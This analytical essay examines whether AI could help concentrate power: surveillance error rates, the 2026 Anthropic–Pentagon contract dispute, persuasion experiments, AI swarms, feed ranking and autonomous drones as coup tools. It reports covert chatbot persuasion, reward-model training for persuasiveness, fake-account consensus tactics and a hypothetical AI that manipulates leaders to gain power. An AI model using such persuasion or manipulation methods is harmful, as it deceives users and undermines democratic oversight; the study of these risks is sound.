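### The calibration dilemma

In November 2022, two years after the study's data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns. They held up blank sheets of paper, which conveyed their message without any words for censors to delete. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions.

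Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma, a problem that no surveillance state can solve with better engineering. Any program that scores people for risk needs a cutoff for whom to flag. A low cutoff flags many innocent people, which gives them a grievance, while a high one misses real opponents. This tradeoff is especially bad when opponents are rare.

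Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organizing against the government. A detector flags 99% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

- Correct flags: 99% of 1,000 = 990
- False flags: 1% of 9,999,000 = 99,990

The police get about 101,000 names, and only about one in 100 is an organizer. The detector is right about 99% of people, but innocent people so outnumber organizers that the 1% it wrongly flags make up almost the whole list.

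Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they conclude that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The arithmetic depends on the detector's error rates and on whom the police scan, and both can change. The table compares the basic case with three invented alternatives.

| Search | People scanned | Organizers among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
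|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, once | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Everyone, with a higher cutoff that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 9,999 | 7% |
| Everyone, then an equally accurate second check of those flagged | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Only the contacts of known organizers | 100,000 | 500 | 495 | 995 | 33% |

General-purpose models could matter most in the second check. If an analyst needs an hour for each of the 101,000 files, the job takes about 50 people a full year. A language model could read the same messages much faster. But the 50% in the table is based on the optimistic assumption that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Both checks could easily misidentify a journalist who writes about protests.

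The last row fits a distinction that Anastasopoulos and Lian draw. They accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but they doubt how well it can sift millions of ordinary people for those who might become a threat.

Improvements in AI do less to weaken their other arguments. People who know what the system flags can change their behavior, for instance by using code words, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person, which makes a model trained on last year's dissidents out of date. The data may also be false because local officials who want to look competent hide incidents when their superiors demand calm and exaggerate the threat when their superiors demand vigilance. A better model doesn't help much if its training data contain reports written to please Beijing.

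Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening controls until people revolt and then loosening them in a hurry. They see this pattern in China's covid health codes. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine them to their homes. Some people got red codes with no explanation and no workable appeal. Public anger grew into protests, and the government abruptly reversed its policy in late 2022. This is only one case, though, and the government was also under economic pressure to end the lockdowns. The police later detained some of the protesters, so the government did not give up political control when it relaxed the covid rules.

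### Does repression need to be accurate?

A list with 99 false flags out of every 100 is a great nuisance for the police, but it can still strongly deter people from organizing protests. A citizen deciding whether to organize one cares how much more danger it would bring. In the example, an organizer has a 99% chance of being on the list and a bystander has a 1% chance, so organizing makes a person 99 times as likely to be listed. The deterrent works as long as people who keep quiet are mostly left alone. If the police detain people almost at random, keeping quiet no longer protects anyone and the deterrent fades.

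A surveillance system may not have to work if people believe that it does. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any cell and no prisoner could tell when the guard was looking. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments get a similar effect by exaggerating what their AI can detect, and call this the "panopticon bluff". They think the bluff is fragile because frightened people pretend to be loyal, so the ruler loses track of how many are disloyal, and because confidence in the system can collapse once people have watched it fail.

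Anastasopoulos and Lian's strongest case is Iran. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who were not wearing the compulsory headscarf, but many women kept defying the rule in public. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Fear of the cameras no longer deterred them, and the regime survived only because its forces and foreign militias were willing to shoot them. They write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

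This can be true alongside the Chinese results. Face recognition threatens people individually, and it works best when protesters are few and each can expect a visit from the police. Once a crowd is too large for the police to detain everyone, being identified is much less of a threat to each person. Surveillance is therefore most useful early on, when it can stop people from finding out how many others agree with them.

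Accuracy doesn't matter when officials already know whom they want to stop. In 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to travel there and protest. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red, which kept them from traveling. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the episode as a failure that damaged trust in the codes. It also shows that officials need little AI to immobilize a known group once everyone depends on an app to move around.

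### Could the same tools break a democracy?

The evidence so far comes from states whose rulers already controlled the police and the courts. Keeping an autocracy in place is a different task from dismantling a democracy, and in one respect it is harder for software, because the organizers an autocrat fears are unknown people among millions. The judges, opposition legislators, editors and senior officers who stand in an elected leader's way are mostly well known. The leader doesn't need a risk score to find them, so the calibration dilemma offers them little protection. An aspiring autocrat would want their locations, their contacts and something to threaten them with.

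In 2024, an intelligence official did not carry out President Yoon's order to help arrest politicians. Yoon might have needed the official less with a system that could track politicians by face or phone, but he would still have needed people to make the arrests.

Much of the necessary data already exists in democracies. According to *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, US agencies buy cell phone location data as well as collecting their own records, and efforts to combine data from different agencies are growing. The essay adds that face-recognition tools such as Clearview AI have helped identify and punish protesters, and that platforms such as Palantir can combine commercial data with government files. The tools are also easy to buy. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies became about three times as likely to start exporting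 after a local government hired them following unrest.

Courts and newspapers in democracies can object to surveillance, and this sometimes works. In 2019 the Moscow subway's face-recognition system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a one-man demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using the technology this way, without strict legal safeguards, had violated his privacy. Russia had already stopped recognizing the court, but the ruling is a precedent for countries that still do. A government removing checks one at a time would have good reason to weaken the courts before expanding camera surveillance.

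Surveillance can't supply the votes and rulings that democratic backsliding depends on, but a leader could use it to identify which legislators to pressure and which officials to dismiss. There is little causal evidence about how much that helps, and none of it is as careful as the Chinese study.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought over whether a contract could rule out such uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself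 since that September, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

The Pentagon and Amodei disagreed about whether the law allows mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in it and that it was illegal, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei objected that some of it is legal. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, under law written before AI could combine those records. If Amodei is right, the Pentagon could keep a promise to obey the law and still conduct some mass surveillance.

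On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3.

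Because the department relied on two different laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access deployed systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

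The government's side also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier with a veto over lawful operations would answer only to its owners. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical case that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Anthropic replies, in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the appeals court has given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

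Anthropic filed that petition on October 13, asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. It was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

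In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. The department denies wanting to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and nothing in Lin's account of the facts shows that it planned to. But the case shows that a supplier's terms would be a weak check on a government that did. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. A model can refuse requests itself, as the commercial version of Claude did with some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the government's lawyers cited that episode against the company. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Even Lin, who found for Anthropic on nearly everything,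 wrote that the department is free to choose its supplier, so a final victory for Anthropic in court would not stop the department from buying a model without the restrictions.

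## Can AI persuasion and propaganda decide who governs?

Unlike surveillance, AI that changed people's minds cheaply and reliably could help an elected leader win the votes needed to change the law, or help convince officers that a coup is winning. Such AI might not have to be very general, since persuading people doesn't require the ability to fly a drone or run a tax office.

*Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is an early version of this idea. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, describes several tools that already existed in weak form. Analyzers test messages on audiences, feeders choose what people see, chatbots argue with them, and coaches tell a human persuader what to say next. Many persuasive strategies work only after a lot of refinement, and software could refine them using records of millions of conversations, which is more practice than any human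 can get. Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. The largest movements would have the most data and money for improving the tools, so he expected fewer, stronger and more unified ideologies.

He thought progress would "probably be gradual and slow", that defenses would improve too, and that public reasoning would get worse, though not massively. In a later comment he called the subtitle a mistake and said he no longer remembered why he wrote it. He suggested he may have been thinking of a world where AI is used to entrench an ideology, so that AIs boss everyone around without being agents or generally intelligent. The AI could be narrow because humans would still do the planning, fighting and research, and it would only have to keep them devoted. This idea depends on how persuasive such tools are, which researchers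 have since measured in part.

### What one conversation can do

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. People rate their agreement with a political claim from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate the claim again. The effect is the difference, in points, between their ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three persuasion experiments in Britain, with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

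If only the largest models could persuade, the threat would come mainly from the few organizations that control them. Larger models did persuade better, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power that went into training. Two versions of GPT-4o, equal in size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried training models specifically to persuade:

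1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with how much each person's opinion changed.
2. They used these to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a given reply would be.
3. In new conversations, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the most promising one.

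Using a reward model to choose each reply raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a large model was still choosing every reply. The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 successful dialogues. These models didn't need a large model's help, but their average gain was 0.26 points, small enough to be chance.

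A small model can still be general-purpose. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on trillions of words and could discuss hundreds of issues, as a persuader has to. These results suggest that political persuasion takes a general-purpose model, but not one of the best, and certainly not AGI. Anyone who runs an open model can ignore the rules on manipulation that AI companies set for their own services.

The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. So the detailed personal files that a surveillance state collects may add little to its propaganda. The facts didn't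 have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Voters are harder to move on candidates than on policies. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, discussed in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him. About a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect in Canada was nearly three times as large, but it fell by more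 than half when the model could not use facts. Vargiu and Nai say ordinary political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one point. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which few voters would expect from a chatbot at home.

### Against champions and canvassers

Human campaigners are also persuasive, so AI changes political campaigns most if it outperforms them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

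| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments convincingly beat the AI. The debaters then spent eight hours practicing against it and studying what it would have said in their place, but still finished 4.1 points behind.

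The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its superhuman ability was rather specific, in that it could produce many relevant claims very quickly. This may help less in a speech or on a doorstep, where people would not listen to 294 words at every turn.

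Conversations can also change behavior. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. A party using such a system would have to argue with voters shortly before the election, or keep arguing with them.

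### Getting people to have the conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss politics. A company with a popular chatbot might instead try to influence users during ordinary conversations. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because it was so blatant, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed for months.

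Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test whether covert persuasion changes political views. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

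Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on a broader three-question measure was just large enough to detect. The single open conversation changed support for the payment by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. The mentions were also weak, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities heard over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

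Even with this restrained approach, the covert group was more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The perceived bias could make the chatbot even less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot takes sides. Outsiders can also check for covert persuasion by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

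Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model itself to persuade. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect covert persuasion to work even less well on a polarizing issue or in a major election.

### From points to votes

A persuasive message affects an election only if voters receive it and accept it, the two steps that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. It also has to last until people vote. Suppose a campaign's chatbots reach 5% of voters and raise its candidate's support among them by 4 percentage points, and half of that change lasts until election day. The candidate's share of the vote then rises by

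0.05 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points.

In a hypothetical country with 10 million voters, chatbots promoting one candidate reach 500,000 people and win over 20,000 of them. On election day, 10,000 of those still support that candidate. If all 10,000 would otherwise have voted for the main rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

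| Voters reached | Change among them | Share that lasts | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | Half | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 21 points | Half | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 4 points | Half | 1 point |
| 50% | 1 point | All | 0.5 points |

The second row uses the effect of the open conversation about basic income, which is far larger than any effect achieved with a presidential candidate. The last row is for a hypothetical company whose chatbot is used by half the electorate and argues covertly until election day. It uses the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The company would achieve about as much as a campaign that held extraordinarily persuasive conversations with 5% of voters.

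Small changes can decide close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But no one can count on an election being that close, and rivals can use the same chatbots. To be sure of winning, an attacker would need a large audience that the other side could not reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every party uses the same few models, power may pass to the companies that decide which positions those models produce arguments for.

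### What feeds do

The programs that rank social media feeds are the clearest case of narrow AI working on a mass scale. A typical one predicts how likely a user is to reply to, share or linger over each post, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. It can't write a sentence or hold an argument, but it already influences what hundreds of millions of people see, including people who don't seek out politics.

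Researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments around the 2020 US election. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that two of them did not make people's attitudes less polarized or extreme. One showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and the other showed them less reshared content. Turning off Facebook's ranking algorithm also had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

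An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users (nearly 5,000, according to Bocconi University) to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The ranked feed showed them more posts from conservatives and activists, and fewer from traditional news outlets.

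Switching the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had little effect, Nature Asia reports. X's algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they could still see those accounts after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off would miss this effect, which may explain the results on Facebook, where researchers took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years.

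Ranking can also make politics less hostile. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Moving hostile partisan posts up increased dislike of the other party, and moving them down reduced it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking programs. Three of its ten main outcomes changed significantly, including polarization, which fell.

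None of this shows that a feed can decide who governs. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party people identified with, and changing people's priorities does not necessarily change their votes. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X meant to help conservatives. But such experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that they miss how ranking changes what people post. Politicians and journalists who want an audience learn what the algorithm rewards, so its owner may have more influence over who gets heard than over how any one reader votes.

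### Crowds of artificial people

People who don't own a platform can use fake accounts to try to mislead its users and manipulate its ranking program. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI to make such campaigns far more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older bots were easier to catch because they copied one another's messages or posted at the same times.

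A swarm could change people's opinions without making a convincing argument. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, because they assume that those others considered the matter separately. If one operator runs a thousand of the accounts that agree, their agreement is not evidence for the opinion, but readers can't easily tell that the accounts are linked. Swarms could also drive a journalist or candidate out of public life with a flood of abuse that looks spontaneous. In the most extreme scenario, they would spread so much doubt about courts and election officials that the public would accept a postponed election or the rejection of certified results.

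Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims", and the evidence for them is much thinner than the description. Their main historical case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that employed people to run fake accounts on Twitter around the 2016 US election. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits of relying on human staff.

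AI would lower the cost of writing posts, but it's less clear that it would get them to people outside that 1%. That depends on the platforms, and the companies that run them have mixed motives. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but users may leave if they can't find humans to talk to.

Schroeder and colleagues have firmer evidence that people are trying such methods. Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into language models' training data.

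Swarms might be more dangerous in a coup than in an election. A voter has to stay persuaded until polling day, but officers deciding whether to join a coup only have to believe for one night that it has succeeded. Thousands of fake accounts posing as independent soldiers and neighbors could create that belief by reporting that the army had changed sides, at least until officers telephoned one another. No one seems to have tested this, and testing it ethically would be hard. The operation would need general-purpose models that can act as agents, though human plotters could supply the political judgment.

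### Elections since 2024

Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon. People distrust political messages, campaigns compete for scarce attention, and AI gives propagandists only a limited advantage in producing misinformation. He compares the current alarm to that over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that supposedly used personal data to sway American and British voters in 2016. Later research largely debunked the claims about its methods. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news organizations will erode trust in them. His argument fits the evidence from ordinary chatbot use, but it applies less to a platform owner who deliberately changes what everyone sees.

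Romania is the hardest case for this view. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election after a surge of attention on TikTok. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign that used thousands of accounts and paid influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on December 6, two days before the runoff. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which was held in May 2025 and won by the centrist Nicușor Dan.

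The documents are evidence of a campaign, but they don't show how many votes it changed, and many Romanians had their own reasons to reject the established parties. The campaign also needed very little advanced AI. It relied mainly on people, coordinated accounts and TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is a narrow AI system. The judges changed the outcome. Their decision may have protected the election from manipulation, but it also shows how an incumbent could benefit from a real or invented influence campaign if the courts were willing to cancel an unwelcome result.

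The best available figures for the US midterm elections of November 2026 measure how often voters gave chatbots a chance to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms. So many people use chatbots that even these shares amount to a lot of conversations. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

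### Persuading a few people instead

A dictator may need the support of only a few generals and police chiefs, so an AI that could win over a dozen people might not need to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, describes an AI that helps several ambitious politicians and puts more effort into those who make progress. The AI could fail for years, as Lenin did, and wait for a crisis. The essay predicts that the heads of AI companies would be the first targets, because they are inclined to think well of what they have built and their models write software that runs almost everywhere.

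The essay argues that AI can already control people, citing users who have wrecked their lives under delusions that a chatbot encouraged. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases also don't show that an AI can get a chosen person to take a specific action. The participants in the persuasion experiments had little at stake, whereas a general who joins a coup risks prison.

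The persuader in the essay is also a superintelligence. Choosing allies, judging their characters and steering them through years of politics demands much broader ability than arguing about basic income. A human plotter could use a narrower AI, like Kokotajlo's coach, because the plotter would choose the targets and the timing, and the AI would only suggest what to say.

One reader of the essay doubts that superhuman persuasion will arrive soon, because evolution shaped people to persuade one another but not to do mathematics, and because an AI has to wait a long time to learn whether a slow manipulation has worked. Another asks what a highly persuasive AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to keep civilization running. A third replies that it would convince everyone it was safe and hurry them into building robots that could take over their work. Until those robots existed,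 the AI would depend on the people it had persuaded, and any of them could change their minds.

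## Could weapons and hacking systems replace the soldiers a coup needs?

A plotter whose machines could take and hold a capital wouldn't have to win over the soldiers stationed there. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how close machines are to doing soldiers' work. Russia's forces greatly outnumber Ukraine's, and the Ukrainian military wants unmanned systems to take over direct combat, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews.

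### What the weapons do by themselves

Many Ukrainian attack drones are small quadcopters that carry explosives and send their pilot live video. Software can now handle much of a flight, though different drones automate different steps:

1. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans a route for each drone in a group so that they don't collide.
2. The drone finds its way without satellite signals, which the enemy often jams, by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images.
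3. A neural network trained on combat footage picks out vehicles, tanks and other likely targets.
4. Once the pilot has chosen a target, the drone steers itself for about the last 500 meters.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones whose operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes drones that navigate by map matching. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test pilot lock onto a moving car and let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the target. CSIS found that automating the approach to the target raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine.

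These systems all use narrow AI. Ukrainian companies train small models for single functions and run them on cheap chips. The Decoder reports in *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* that one such guidance module costs $50 to $100. Its maker told NPR that the technology is "very different" from the AI in the data centers that power Claude. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in 2025 that such drones can do the tasks they have been trained for but cannot reason well enough to adapt to the battlefield without people. The drones' ability to coordinate is also limited. Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions in which drones autonomously determined which would strike first, Euromaidan Press reports, but larger swarms have been harder to build than expected.

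Ukraine's official position is that a soldier always chooses the target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a drone developer's account of a mid-2024 test in which ten drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human involvement. Ukraine has not confirmed the account. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2. CSIS's finding that full autonomy did not exist on the battlefield rests on older evidence. By late 2026, policy probably did as much as technical limits to keep people involved in targeting decisions, and someone plotting a coup could ignore that policy.

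### How many people the machines still need

Ground robots are more relevant to a coup than flying bombs because they can stay where they are sent. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). But most of these robots are used for transport. In one leading brigade, about 95% of tasks involve delivering supplies or evacuating casualties, and only 2% are combat (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

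The most impressive combat example is a robot with a heavy machine gun that defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with no infantry beside it but plenty of human help. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that its operator sat about 10 kilometers away and fired when aerial drones spotted someone approaching. A crew about 4 kilometers behind the line serviced it every two days, which took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries (Charter97, 2026). Most robots don't last that long under fire. Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026) reports that those near the city of Kupiansk now survive three or four missions, down from 12 to 15.

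Drone forces employ many people. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?* puts Ukraine's drone program at about 80,000 personnel, of whom 25,000 to 40,000 are active combat pilots. Russia's drone units had 101,000 people in April 2026 and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year-End*. Even a small attack drone may have a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer. Drones also need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay ahead of the enemy's defenses, according to an estimate cited in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*.

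A coup needs less of this support than a war because it is much shorter. Plotters could stockpile charged batteries and working drones, and would have little use for an update that arrived six weeks later. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, and a robot like the one at the intersection would need servicing about three times in that period. The plotters would still depend on the people who arm, launch and direct the machines during those days.

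Automation is reducing the number of soldiers a coup needs. In a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group, one pilot can handle up to five bomber drones, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Suppose a plotter wants 50 bombers over a capital and has 50 pilots, but only 10 would obey an unlawful order. With one pilot for each drone, those 10 can fly only 10 drones. If each can handle five, they can fly all 50, and the plotter doesn't have to persuade anyone else to join.

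Plotters might also replace pilots who refuse to take part. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. But LSE IDEAS (2026) cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. Both could be right if novices can hit an obvious target but struggle once the enemy adapts. In a coup against a surprised government, novices might face mostly obvious targets.

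### What holding a capital requires

Nobody has tested machines at the jobs involved in holding a capital, so this comparison extrapolates from their work in Ukraine.

| Job | What machines could do in late 2026 | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a street or square | Fire on anyone who approaches, under remote control | People to reload and recharge them, and a way to stop a crowd without a massacre |
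| Guarding a ministry that has to keep working | Match faces against a list of staff | Judgment about visitors, excuses and forged orders |
| Searching buildings and arresting people | Look through windows and follow a person outdoors | Robots that can open doors, search a crowded room and restrain someone without killing them |
| Telling allies from opponents | Recognize known people and vehicles | A way to tell which side an officer is now on |
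| Negotiating with a garrison or legislature | Draft offers or hold a conversation, using a general-purpose model | Someone whose promises the other side believes |

Shooting at whatever approaches makes some sense on a front line, where most of the people approaching are enemy soldiers. In Seoul in 2024, the troops had to pick lawmakers out of a crowd of citizens, staff and journalists, and stop them without starting a massacre. Ukraine won't let ground robots decide whom to kill, partly because the robots operate where civilians live, an analyst told Washington Technology.

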